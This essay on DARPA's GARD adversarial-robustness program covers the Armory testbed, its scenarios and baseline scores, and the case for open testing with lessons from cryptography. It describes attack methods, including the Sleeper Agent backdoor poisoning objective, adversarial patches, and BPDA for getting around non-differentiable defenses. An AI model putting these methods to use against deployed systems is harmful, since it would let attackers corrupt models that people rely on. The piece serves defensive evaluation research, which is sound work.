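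The CIFAR-10 figures on RobustBench give a rough idea of how hard the image targets were. AutoAttack cuts the undefended network's accuracy from 94.78% to zero. Under the same attack, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues has an accuracy of 44.04%, and the leader in April 2026 has 73.71%. With the 2017 network as the baseline, the leader has a DFOM of 0.78 and a DIBD of 1.67, so it would have met the second-phase target for DFOM but missed the one for DIBD. Even a perfect defense would have a DIBD of only 2.15, short of the final target of 3. The comparison is approximate because the three networks differ in design and GARD planned to use larger pictures and other kinds of attack.

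Both ratios also vary with the sample of inputs, so DARPA asked for their whole distribution and wanted the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of the values from random samples. In the usual statistical sense, only a tenth of the samples exceed the 90th percentile, so most could fall short of the target. DARPA may instead have meant that nine samples in ten had to reach the target, which is much stricter. Under either reading, the rule accounts for chance differences between samples but not for attacks that nobody has tried.

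### Only published attacks

DARPA limited GARD to attacks published before or during the program's four years. Developing new attacks for use in the research was out of scope. If a project had too few published attacks to work with, the government would negotiate changes to it.

DARPA gave no reason for this rule in the solicitation, but several seem likely. Outsiders can repeat a test that uses published attacks, and competing defenses face the same attacks. Many attacks also already existed in 2019, while DARPA described a field increasingly pessimistic about finding defenses, so it made sense to fund defenses. DARPA also expected to let the teams publish their work without restrictions, which would have made any new attack available to real attackers.

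Draper's interview with Federal News Network suggests another reason. Draper said that the new algorithms were meant to stop known attacks, while the theory was meant to cover "the unknown attack — the attack we haven't thought of yet." This division of work makes sense if the theory succeeds, but the proofs available in 2019, such as the one for randomized smoothing, covered only small changes under a particular measure of distance. GARD's scenarios went well beyond such changes.

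The rule left little room for adaptive attacks, which had exposed most of the failed defenses before 2019. The testbed team could adapt published attacks, but DARPA's examples were adaptations to a scenario, such as making a digital attack work in the physical world or under black-box conditions. According to DARPA, the literature in 2019 contained no physical attacks on audio systems, so testers who wanted one had to rework a digital attack or wait for somebody to publish one. DARPA did not assign any team the separate job of adapting attacks to defenses.

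How much this rule matters depends on what counted as a new attack. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues used only known techniques but combined them differently for each defense. If GARD's testers could do the same, the rule excluded little that mattered. If a new objective or combination counted as a new attack, the program would have tested defenses in more realistic scenarios, but with the kind of static test that had already misled people.

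Even a generous reading leaves a delay between the invention of an attack and its use in a test. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, introduced a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training data. A defender against BadNets, the 2017 backdoor, can look for mislabeled training pictures that contain the patch. Sleeper Agent leaves the labels correct and makes only faint changes to the pictures. It chooses the changes by minimizing

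$$1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}\|\,\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}\|}.$$

$L_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the altered pictures. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is a loss that falls as the model learns to assign the attacker's chosen label to pictures with the patch. The expression is zero when both gradients point the same way, in which case a training step on the altered pictures also teaches the model to respond to the patch.

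When Sleeper Agent altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, a model of the type the attacker had planned for gave the attacker's label to 85% of the targeted pictures carrying the patch. The model was 92.16% accurate on clean pictures, compared with 92.31% for a model trained on clean data. A defense that removed every training picture with a visible patch could pass a test based on BadNets but do nothing against Sleeper Agent. Armory included Sleeper Agent among its attacks by October 2022, 16 months after the paper appeared, but such a test can't include methods that attackers keep secret.

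GARD helped fund *Sleeper Agent*, and *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), which describes another new attack, also lists the program as a sponsor. Both papers had other funders, so GARD's money may have paid for other parts of the work. The solicitation ruled out new attacks only "for use in advancing their research." DARPA may have read this as a limit on the attacks teams used in GARD's own tests, which would have left teams free to publish new attacks elsewhere.

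In March 2025 DARPA was recruiting for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a program with nearly the opposite priorities to GARD's. SABER is meant to assemble a team of attackers and send it against existing military systems, beginning with a self-driving ground vehicle and a drone. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, program manager Bastian (2025) complained that most academic work had ignored physically feasible attacks and the larger system around the model. DARPA told applicants in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that new kinds of attack were a heavy focus and that it was not interested in defenses. SABER can therefore try attacks that GARD's rule excluded, but participants need DARPA's approval before they publish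 anything, so other researchers will find its results much harder to check.

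## 2020 to 2024: the Armory testbed, its scenarios and its results

GARD needed software that let one group build a defense and another test it under the same conditions. This software, Armory, was developed mainly by Two Six Technologies, a contractor in Arlington, Virginia. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* also credits the program's shared tools to IBM, the University of Chicago, Google Research and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. Armory's developers published reference scores for many of its scenarios, usually with a very simple defense, and these scores are the best public record of what the testbed could measure.

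### How Armory repeats a test

A defense's score also depends on details of the test, such as the version of a software library or the number of steps an attack takes. Armory collects these choices in one configuration file, which specifies the data, the model, the attack and its settings, any defense, and the measures. The file also identifies a container, a packaged copy of the system software and libraries that the test needs. Each release comes with its own containers, according to Armory's *Docker*, so two laboratories can run the same test on the same software.

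One command then runs the whole evaluation. Armory downloads any container, data or model weights it lacks, as its *Getting Started* explains, then runs the test, saves the scores and removes the container. It sets the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices, so an attack that starts from a random pattern can reuse that pattern in the next run. Armory's source code includes checksums, short codes used to detect changes in data files. If a tester overrides a system setting when starting a run, the program copies the change into the configuration, so the saved record shows the setting used.

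Most of the attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which later did badly in parts of the AttackBench comparison. ART began outside GARD as a way for academics to share code, and DARPA (2021) wanted GARD to make it a definitive standard. Armory requires every attack and defense to follow ART's format, so a tester can swap one for another by editing the configuration file.

A library of ready-made attacks makes static tests easy to run, but Armory also accepts custom attacks, and its code includes tutorials on adaptive attacks. An early version of Armory's *Scenarios* said that defenses would face adaptive attacks in nearly every scenario. GARD's evaluators therefore intended to tailor attacks to defenses, despite DARPA's rule against developing new attacks. The extent to which they did so is not public.

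Laboratories that repeat a test exactly also repeat its mistakes. Armory's release notes, collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*, describe a mistake in how Armory ran Witches' Brew, a poisoning attack that makes a model mislabel a few pictures chosen in advance. The attack needs a trained model to calculate how to alter the training data, but Armory gave it an untrained one until version 0.15.3. Every laboratory using earlier versions would have got the same wrong result, with any defense looking better than it was. Sleeper Agent, the backdoor attack from 2021, also needed several rounds of fixes.

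### One run from start to finish

One of Armory's later scenarios tests software that tracks pedestrians in video. The videos come from CARLA, a driving simulator, and show several people walking on city streets. The tracker has to draw a box around each person in every frame and keep track of who is who. It combines Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, with ByteTrack, a method for linking detections from one frame to the next.

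The attacker tries to make the tracker perform badly and may change only a green rectangle that appears in every frame, filling it with any pattern. The pattern must stay the same throughout the video, as a printed poster would, although its apparent size and shape change as the camera moves. According to Armory's *Scenarios*, the data include a record of the lighting, which the software uses to make the inserted pattern look physically present. The attacker can prepare the pattern before the video plays.

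Armory first runs the tracker on the unaltered videos to get a clean score. The attack then places a starting pattern in the green area, adjusts it for perspective and lighting, measures the tracker's error and changes the pattern to increase that error. After a fixed number of changes, Armory runs the tracker on the altered videos and computes the score again. For a defended run, it compresses each frame as a JPEG before passing it to the tracker. The compression discards fine detail, which should weaken the attack if it depends on that detail.

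The main score is HOTA (higher order tracking accuracy), which combines two others. Detection accuracy (DetA) falls when the tracker misses people or reports people who aren't there. If it finds 60 people, misses 20 and invents 20, its DetA is 60 out of 100, or 0.6. Association accuracy (AssA) measures how consistently the tracker follows the same person over time. For a set $A$ of thresholds $\alpha$, each of which says how closely a predicted box must match the real one,

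$$\mathrm{HOTA} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\alpha \in A} \sqrt{\mathrm{DetA}_\alpha \cdot \mathrm{AssA}_\alpha}.$$

A tracker that is good at only one of the two tasks therefore gets a low score. On clean videos, the undefended tracker had an average DetA of 0.49 and an average AssA of 0.62. The square root of their product is 0.55, which matches the tracker's HOTA.

Armory supplies two attacks for this scenario. Adversarial Patch follows the gradient through every step between the pattern and the tracker's error, including the one that places the pattern in the scene. Robust DPatch works with a placement step that has no usable gradient. Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* gives the results on 20 videos:

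| Defense | Attack | DetA | AssA | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| None | Robust DPatch, 1,000 steps | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| None | Adversarial Patch, 100 steps | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| JPEG compression | None | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| JPEG compression | Robust DPatch, 1,000 steps | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| JPEG compression | Adversarial Patch | not run | not run | not run |

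Adversarial Patch did far more damage with a tenth of the steps. Nearly all of the damage was to detection, so the pattern mostly made the tracker miss people or detect people who weren't there, rather than confuse one person with another.

Compression lowered the tracker's score more than Robust DPatch, the weaker attack, did. The compressed tracker scored 0.42 without an attack, while the plain tracker scored 0.48 under Robust DPatch. An operator who expected only that attack would do better with no defense.

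### Why the missing result matters

Armory's developers did not run the stronger attack on the defended tracker because their JPEG compression was not fully differentiable. The compression rounds numbers, which breaks the gradient the attack needs to run.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published a remedy for this, BPDA, in 2018, four years before Armory added the scenario. It suits compression well because a compressed picture looks much like the original. A cruder option was to compute the pattern on the undefended tracker and test whether it still worked after compression. Either method would have filled the gap, at least roughly.

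Without that result, the defended tracker's 0.34 is only an upper bound from the weaker of two attacks. The undefended tracker's 0.32 comes from the stronger one, so a reader who compared each tracker's lowest score might conclude that compression helps slightly, although the table contains no evidence for that.

Another scenario suggests how loose such a bound can be. It tests an object detector on overhead images of simulated streets. The detector is scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds more of the objects with fewer false detections. In Armory's published results for version 0.18.1, the undefended detector scored 0.78 on clean images, 0.69 under Robust DPatch and 0.01 under Adversarial Patch. The compressed detector scored 0.62 on clean images and 0.50 under Robust DPatch, and again there was no result for Adversarial Patch.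 The 0.50 is very weak evidence that the defense works, because the only attack tried on it had lowered the undefended detector's score by just 0.09.

Adversarial Patch could run against one defended detector, a version that also receives depth data, meaning the distance to each point in the scene. With ordinary and depth data together, the attack changed both. These are the mAP scores on three sets of 20 to 25 images:

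| Images | No defense, clean | No defense, attacked | Defense, clean | Defense, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Test set for invented objects | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Test set for missed objects | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The defense made no real difference on the first set and did worse than no defense on the other two, although it improved every clean score. The sets are small, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but they give no reason to assume that the missing results would have been good.

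### Pasted patches and rendered ones

Armory's term for the patches in its CARLA scenarios is "physical-like." The software pastes them into finished pictures, correcting for angle and light. The simulator can instead draw the patch as part of the scene, where weather, materials and nearby objects affect how it looks. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, using the setup of GARD's seventh evaluation. Most of them worked at Intel, which led one of the GARD teams, and GARD helped fund the work.

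They had to rebuild the 20 scenes because the data GARD released lacked information the simulator needed. They then attacked Armory's own detector and measured its average precision, counting a detection as correct if its box overlapped the real one by at least 50%. The detector scored 44.81% without a patch. A patch computed without using the simulator lowered the score only to 38.73% when the simulator rendered it into the scenes. That attack used the same optimizer, step size and number of steps as the one that had cut Armory's mAP from 0.78 to 0.01 with pasted patches.

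Xu and colleagues then used the simulator to render the patch at every step of the attack. The renderer has no usable gradient, so they applied the 2018 remedy again and replaced it with a simple perspective transformation for the backward pass. The detector's score fell to zero. Even a patch that began as an ordinary street painting, with no color value changed by more than 8 out of 255, lowered the score from 43.29% to 4.22%.

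The pasted test therefore gave a roughly accurate estimate of how badly the detector could fail, but the patches it produced mostly would not have worked in the scene. A defense that removes only the kind of pattern that pasting produces can pass GARD's version of the test and still fail against patches made for the rendered scene. The simulator is closer to a real street than the pasted test is, but it still doesn't fully reproduce one.

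### Photographs of printed patches

GARD also had real photographs from *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020), a set of more than 1,000 pictures of printed adversarial patches in public places. The researchers designed each patch to make one of three object detectors report something that wasn't there, such as a particular animal or vehicle, and photographed the patches from different distances and angles in varying light. The patches often failed under these uncontrolled conditions, but some still produced the intended false detection, usually in the detector they were designed for and occasionally in another.

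Braunegg and colleagues also tried to detect the patches. A detector trained on artificial examples of the patches worked well, and so did methods that only looked for anything unusual in the picture. But the people who made the patches had not tried to evade these methods. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner did try to evade detectors, and they succeeded against all ten they studied.

APRICOT can't be used to run that stronger test, because the patches in its photographs can't be redesigned. They are a fixed set of attacks computed for three old models.

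The patches in *APRICOT* are real but can't adapt to a defense. Dynamic APRICOT (DAPRICOT) was built to remove this limit. Its photographs show real places with a green board where the patch would go. It has 15 scenes, each photographed with boards of three shapes at three distances, three heights and three camera angles, for a total of 1,215 combinations. The data include the natural lighting, so a tester can design a new patch for any defense and insert it into a real photograph, although the patch itself is never printed. *REAP* (2022) is a later and larger benchmark for realistic patches.

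In the DAPRICOT scenario, the attacker wants the detector to report the patch as a particular object. Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* gives the share of attempts that succeeded on 100 pictures:

| Attack | No defense | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Robust DPatch | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Masked PGD, the stronger attack, is ordinary PGD confined to the area of the patch. In this case it was run on the defended model, and compression clearly did nothing to stop it. Robust DPatch succeeded slightly more often with compression than without, but the difference is about five pictures and may be chance.

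### Speech, satellite images, video and poisoned data

The remaining scenarios covered much of what DARPA had found missing in earlier tests. Their threat models usually assumed that a person might glance at the system's inputs but would not study them, so an attacker could use changes that nobody would notice at a glance and, in some scenarios, a visible patch that looked harmless. For some attacks, Armory's developers told testers to use their own judgment about the size of the change. This is realistic, but it makes different testers' results hard to compare.

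In the speech scenario, a program transcribes recordings of people reading aloud. The attacker may want any wrong transcript, a particular phrase, or a sentence that reverses the speaker's meaning while changing only a few words. The added noise must be at least 20 decibels quieter than the speech, or at most a hundredth of its power. Another scenario asks a program to identify which of 40 people is speaking.

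Two scenarios use overhead images. One sorts aerial photographs into 45 kinds of scene, and the attacker has to find a single pattern that works on all the photographs, as someone preparing a physical attack would. The other combines radar and optical images to classify the local climate zone, and the attacker can alter only one of the two types. In the video scenario, a program recognizes which of 101 actions a person is performing, such as playing a sport.

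The baseline defense in all of these is a form of compression. The speech figures in the table are the share of words transcribed wrongly, so lower is better. The other figures are accuracies.

| Scenario and attack | Clean | Attacked | Clean, compressed | Attacked, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, PGD noise at 20 decibels | 10% | 46% | 13% | 53% |
| Aerial photographs, one faint pattern for all | 93% | 6% | 92% | 40% |
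| Aerial photographs, one patch for all | 93% | 23% | 92% | 21% |
| Radar and optical, patch on 5% of either | 58% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| Video, border covering 10% of each frame | 92% | 0% | 93% | 3% |
| Video, very faint change to selected frames | 92% | 0% | 92% | 81% |

The radar result gives the most reason to doubt that a second sensor will make a system safe. A patch covering 5% of one image reduced accuracy to zero, even though the other image was untouched. The model had been trained to combine its two sources of data, but not to discount one when they disagreed.

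Compression did well in two rows of the table, those for aerial photographs and video. For the aerial photographs, the testers computed the attack on the undefended model and then applied it to the defended one, so the attacker did not know about the compression. For video, accuracy with compression was 81% under the attack in the table, which changed pixel values by at most about 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, but fell to 23% when the attack could change them by about 4.

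The poisoning scenarios cover image classifiers, object detectors and a program that recognizes spoken commands. The attacker hides a trigger in part of the training data, such as a picture of bullet holes on a traffic sign or the sound of a car horn. Armory compares each defense with two artificial defenses. A "perfect filter" removes exactly the poisoned examples, and a "random filter" removes examples regardless of whether they are poisoned. These comparisons show how much of a defense's benefit comes from finding the poison and how much of any loss of accuracy comes from having less data.

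Armory also checks whether a defense is unfair to unusual data. A filter for odd training examples might remove a rare but legitimate type of traffic sign along with the poisoned ones. The testers divide each class into two groups, then compare how often the filter removes examples from each group and how accurate the finished model is on each. This damage could easily go unnoticed in the overall accuracy, since rare examples have little effect on an average.

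### Scoring compression by DARPA's measure

DARPA's Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM), the share of lost accuracy that a defense recovers, can be computed from these tables. Take xView, a scenario in which a detector looks for 62 kinds of object in satellite images. The attacker can place a square patch in each image, and the defense is again JPEG compression. Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* reports mAP on 100 images. The undefended detector scored 0.284 on clean images. Under Masked PGD with a patch of 50 by 50 pixels it scored 0.142, and the defended detector scored 0.139:

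$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{0.139 - 0.142}{0.284 - 0.142} \approx -0.02.$$

With a patch of 75 by 75 pixels, the scores under attack were 0.071 and 0.094:

$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{0.094 - 0.071}{0.284 - 0.071} \approx 0.11.$$

Compression therefore recovered none of the loss in the first case and about a ninth of it in the second. It did worse against Robust DPatch, with a DFOM of −0.38 for the 75-by-75-pixel patch. DARPA's target DFOM for the first phase was 0.3.

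DFOM doesn't measure how much the defense lowers performance when there is no attack. Compression lowered the clean mAP from 0.284 to 0.232, a loss of 0.052, and raised mAP under the larger patch by 0.023. If mAP behaved like a simple average over images, compression would improve the overall score only if more than about 70% of the images contained the larger patch.

In the xView table, the undefended detector scored 0.076 under Masked PGD with a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, slightly more than the 0.071 it scored with the smaller patch, even though a larger patch can do everything a smaller one can if it covers the same spot. On 100 images the difference could be chance, but it could also mean that the attack had not found the best pattern. The 2019 guidelines recommend checking that a larger budget helps in order to catch this second problem.

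The other scenarios show how much DFOM depends on the attack. JPEG compression has a DFOM of 0.39 against the faint pattern on aerial photographs, which is above the first-phase target. Ordinary video compression has a DFOM of 0.88 against the faintest change to video frames, which is above the second-phase target of 0.7. But compression has a DFOM of only −0.03 against the patch on the aerial photographs and 0.03 against the border around the video. DARPA wanted teams to meet the targets across many samples and attacks, so compression would not have passed GARD. However, a team that reported only its best scenario could have met a target with standard compression software.

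### GARD's own results and what became of the program

All these scores are for simple defenses that Armory's developers included as reference points. GARD funded much more sophisticated defenses, and its evaluators tested them repeatedly. The release notes link versions of Armory to the sixth, seventh and eighth evaluations, and the version for the eighth came out in October 2023. Intel Labs and Georgia Tech have published the code and model weights of their submissions, but not the scores. No team's results from any of the evaluations appear to be public.

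Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any defense reached a DFOM of 0.95, or even 0.3. In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said at an event of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and added noise (transcript: CSIS, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024). That may well be true, but it only means that GARD's defenses compared well with others, which were often weak. Outsiders can at least run their own attacks on the Intel and Georgia Tech submissions, which most military research does not allow.

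Turek also said that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon set up in 2022 to spread AI through the armed forces. The office could adapt the tools to military needs, while open-source versions remained available to everyone else. By then the program was closing. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*.

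Two Six retired the original Armory at about the same time. According to a notice reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, the original is only for GARD participants, and everyone else should use its successor, armory-library. DARPA and the US Army funded the new version, an ordinary Python package that engineers can call from their own programs without containers or Armory's configuration files.

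Armory's successor is easier to use but does less to keep tests comparable. Users assemble their own sequence of data, model, attack and defense, and the examples come in a separate package. Two laboratories can still agree on a shared setup, but the software no longer provides one. It also concentrates on evasion attacks, and its developers have only announced plans to cover poisoning attacks, which the original Armory tested in detail.

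Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, a snapshot of the project's activity, lists 73 code changes by three people over a year, the last in about mid-2025, and 61 downloads in a month. The snapshot of the original Armory lists 227 downloads, although its developers had told the public to stop using it. Both download counts are small for a tool that DARPA hoped would set a standard. The new library also requires version 1.15.1 of ART, which is older than the version in the original's last major release, so its users get corrections to ART's attacks only when the few remaining developers update the library.

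## 2017 to 2026: the case for testing in the open

In December 2021 DARPA released GARD's tools, including Armory, the ART library of attacks and the APRICOT photographs of printed patches, for anyone to use. In the announcement by DARPA (2021), Bruce Draper, the program's manager, defended the release by saying that cryptographers had improved their technology through "letting people take a run at things," and that GARD wanted to build a similar community. Draper also said that people often trust a system because they know it "has been tested by a skilled evaluator with the right tools and data." DARPA offered the release as a starting point for all three. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, Draper added that the aim was to spread knowledge so that developers could build defenses into their systems.

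### From disclosure to trust

In open testing, a designer publishes how a system works. Many people attack it independently and publish any flaws they find, and the designer repairs the system or gives it up. The argument for this process is that if a design is still unbroken after years of it, users have a good reason to trust the design.

The chance that open testing finds a flaw depends on how many attackers there are and whether they work independently. Suppose a design has a flaw and each of $n$ attackers has a probability $q$ of finding it. If they work independently, the probability that all of them miss it is $(1-q)^n$. With 20 attackers and $q = 0.1$, that is 12%. If all 20 run the same attack from the same library, they count as one attacker, and the probability that they all miss it is 90%.

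It also matters how many designs of that kind are flawed to begin with. If that share is $s$, the probability that a surviving design is flawed is

$$\frac{s(1-q)^n}{s(1-q)^n + (1-s)}.$$

If the same 20 independent attackers all fail to break a defense, the chance that it is still flawed is 11% if half of all designs are flawed, but 70% if 95% are. In the second case, it would take 48 attackers to lower the chance to 11%. These numbers are invented, but the record of vision defenses up to 2020 looks much closer to 95% than to 50%, so a new defense that has survived only a few attacks deserves very little trust.

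### How ciphers earn trust

The case for disclosure rests on Kerckhoffs' principle, that designers should assume the enemy knows their method. A determined enemy will probably obtain a secret design eventually, and until then secrecy mostly keeps friendly experts from finding the flaws. The principle doesn't require whoever finds a flaw to publish it at once.

NIST applies the principle through open contests. One produced the cipher AES, which NIST adopted in 2001. Others have looked for post-quantum schemes, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. NIST publishes the proposals so that many people can look for flaws before anyone depends on them. Rival designers also have an obvious reason to attack each other's work, a reason that Carlini thought was missing in machine learning. Several post-quantum proposals failed during these reviews, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses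 with Claude* (2026) recounts. Researchers broke one of them, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop.

Cryptographers can also say exactly what a cipher has to do. Imagine an attacker $A$ who may submit any messages and see the results. The results come either from the cipher $E_k$ with a secret key $k$, or from a random scrambling $R$ of all possible message blocks, and the attacker has to guess which. The attacker's advantage is

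$$\left|\Pr\left[A^{E_k} = 1\right] - \Pr\left[A^{R} = 1\right]\right|,$$

where 1 stands for the guess "cipher". The cipher is secure if this stays negligible for every attacker with a realistic amount of computing power.

Nobody has proved that AES meets this definition. Trust in AES comes from 25 years of failed attacks, so it is logically no better founded than trust in a classifier that nobody has broken yet, but attacks on AES fail by a wider margin. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds, and researchers practice on versions with fewer rounds. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview made the best attack on the 7-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The faster attack still needs the encryptions of $2^{105}$ chosen messages, which would take more than a quadrillion years to collect at a billion per second.

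Image classifiers have no such margin. The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench mislabels about a quarter of the pictures under attack, even when the attack is held to a limit on pixel changes that a real attacker could exceed. That limit is exact, but it is a less satisfactory definition of security than ciphers have, because users want a model that correctly labels anything a person can recognize, and nobody can write that as a formula. Cipher designers can also make a cipher safer by adding rounds or lengthening the key. The closest equivalent for classifiers may be adding more noise in randomized smoothing, which quickly makes the model less accurate.

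Even without a margin, publishing a design helps people find its flaws, and arguably helps more when there are many to find. The comparison with AES also makes cryptography look more secure than it is. Public-key schemes, which let strangers communicate securely, depend on a handful of mathematical problems that researchers believe to be hard. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) argues that too few people have studied even the older ones, such as RSA, to be certain that no good attacks remain. The analogy is therefore a good reason to publish defenses and attack them, but a much weaker reason to trust those that survive.

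### HAWK

Both sides can cite HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. HAWK was a candidate in a NIST contest for additional post-quantum signatures and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who guided it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the regular grids of points on which HAWK is based.

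The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier work had proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would make an attack possible, but left open whether this could be done. One of the AI agents working on the problem rejected the idea as infeasible, but another got it to work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, which would have weakened HAWK's main attraction, its efficiency. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the attack became public, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* (2026).

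An advocate of openness can argue that the contest worked. The specification was public, and an outsider with no stake in HAWK found the flaw before anyone had deployed the scheme. The result was easy to check because the attack code recovers keys from a deliberately weakened version in a few hours. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June and published it on NIST's public mailing list in July.

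A skeptic can point to the two years that HAWK survived in public. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of well-known tools. Human experts could therefore have found it, and the likeliest reason they didn't is that too few of them had looked hard enough. A design's survival is evidence of its security only to the extent that skilled people have tried to break it, and time in public is a poor measure of that effort. On balance, HAWK still supports publishing designs, since a secret HAWK would have had the same flaw and fewer people looking for it. But it should make people more cautious about any design whose main credential is its time in public.

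### Public challenges for vision models

Vision researchers began holding open contests in 2017. Mądry's group invited anyone to attack its adversarially trained networks, starting with the one for handwritten digits. The group released the network's design and training code but kept the weights secret at first (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017, *MNIST challenge*). It also published a checksum of the model file, which would have exposed any later swap. Each entry contained altered versions of all 10,000 test digits, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The group sent back the network's prediction for every digit, so attackers could learn from a failed attempt.

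The group published the weights that October and kept a list of white-box attacks until May 2022. It ran a second, similar contest, described in *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017), with a budget of 8 out of 255. The table gives the network's accuracy under the best attacks, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The CIFAR-10 figures run to August 2018.

| Network | Weights | Organizers' best attack | Best outside attack |
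|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Secret | 96.08% | 92.76% |
| MNIST | Public | 89.62% | 88.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Secret | 63.39% | None listed |
| CIFAR-10 | Public | 47.04% | 44.71% |

These are among the best results any vision defense has had in open testing. Nine outsiders appear on the white-box list for MNIST, and in almost four years they lowered the group's own figure by only 1.62 percentage points. Other defenses of the period fell from 50% to zero once outsiders attacked them. The contests showed that the original tests had been honest and competent, though they could not prove that the networks were robust.

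By August 2018, though, only one outsider, Tianhang Zheng, appeared on the white-box list for CIFAR-10. The lists mainly recorded attacks that beat the previous best, so others may have tried and failed without being listed.

The contests also covered only small pixel changes. In September 2018 Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, announced a contest without that limit. Defenders would submit a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains, and attackers could send it any picture they liked, including new photographs and computer-generated images. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, set out the rules:

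- The attacker gets the defense's code and weights.
- An attack counts if every human judge sees, say, a bird and the model confidently answers "bicycle".
- One such mistake breaks the defense.
- A model may abstain on any attack, but on at most 20% of a private set of ordinary pictures, and it must label the rest correctly.
- The first defense to stay unbroken for 90 days after the organizers put a prize on it wins half the prize money. Successful attackers share the other half.

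These rules deal with two weaknesses in the comparison with ciphers by replacing the artificial limit on pixel changes with human judges and by paying attackers. But ninety days is a short trial, given that HAWK lasted two years.

Before the full contest, the organizers held a warm-up with three fixed attacks. They expected it to attract "uninteresting defenses" that stopped only those attacks. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* preserves the results as of April 2020. The leaderboard for birds and bicycles lists only two outside teams. One scored between 95% and 100% on each attack. The other, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, scored 100% on all three in December 2019. The organizers said they were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest.

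It seems that they never did. The contest's code was last changed in September 2020, according to Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a listing updated in December 2025. The most ambitious attempt to test vision models the way cryptographers test ciphers therefore ended as a static test, and nobody knows how long the winning entry would have lasted against people trying to break it.

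For the warm-up, the organizers had trained a small network with the method of Mądry and colleagues to tell two kinds of handwritten digit apart. It labeled all the clean digits correctly but scored 0% when the attack could shift and rotate them. This network was probably weaker than the one from the MNIST challenge, since it also scored only 19.6% against small pixel changes. Even so, the result is a useful warning about the earlier contests, because a defense can do well in public for years under one threat model without anyone learning how it does under another.

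### Practicing on broken defenses

Draper's account of trust depends on a skilled evaluator, and GARD's release included material for training one. Google Research contributed the Self-Study repository, a collection of what DARPA calls "test dummies". Each is a defense that represents a common idea and is known to be broken, and students have to work out how. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, includes 24 "homework-like" defenses, which it credits to Carlini and Alexey Kurakin and which probably come from the same collection.

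When an attack on a test dummy fails, the student can't conclude that the defense is strong, as researchers are tempted to do with a new defense. The student has to keep looking for what went wrong, such as a rounding step that leaves no gradient to follow, and then choose a suitable fix. Zimmermann and colleagues later based their test of attacks on the same idea.

DARPA said that researchers often believed a defense would work across a range of attacks, then found that it failed against minor variations. Practice at breaking defenses that students know are flawed should make that mistake less common. It is still easier than attacking a new defense, where the attacker has to decide when to stop without knowing whether there is a flaw to find.

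### When to withhold an attack

The most obvious objection to open testing is that it also teaches attackers. This objection is fairly weak for GARD, because the program used only published attacks. The release made those attacks easier to use but revealed little that was new. Two Six did keep Armory's successor on a closed server in 2023, but the reason was more bureaucratic. According to Two Six Labs' *Open source strategy*, the Pentagon office behind the project had not fully decided how to handle open-source software.

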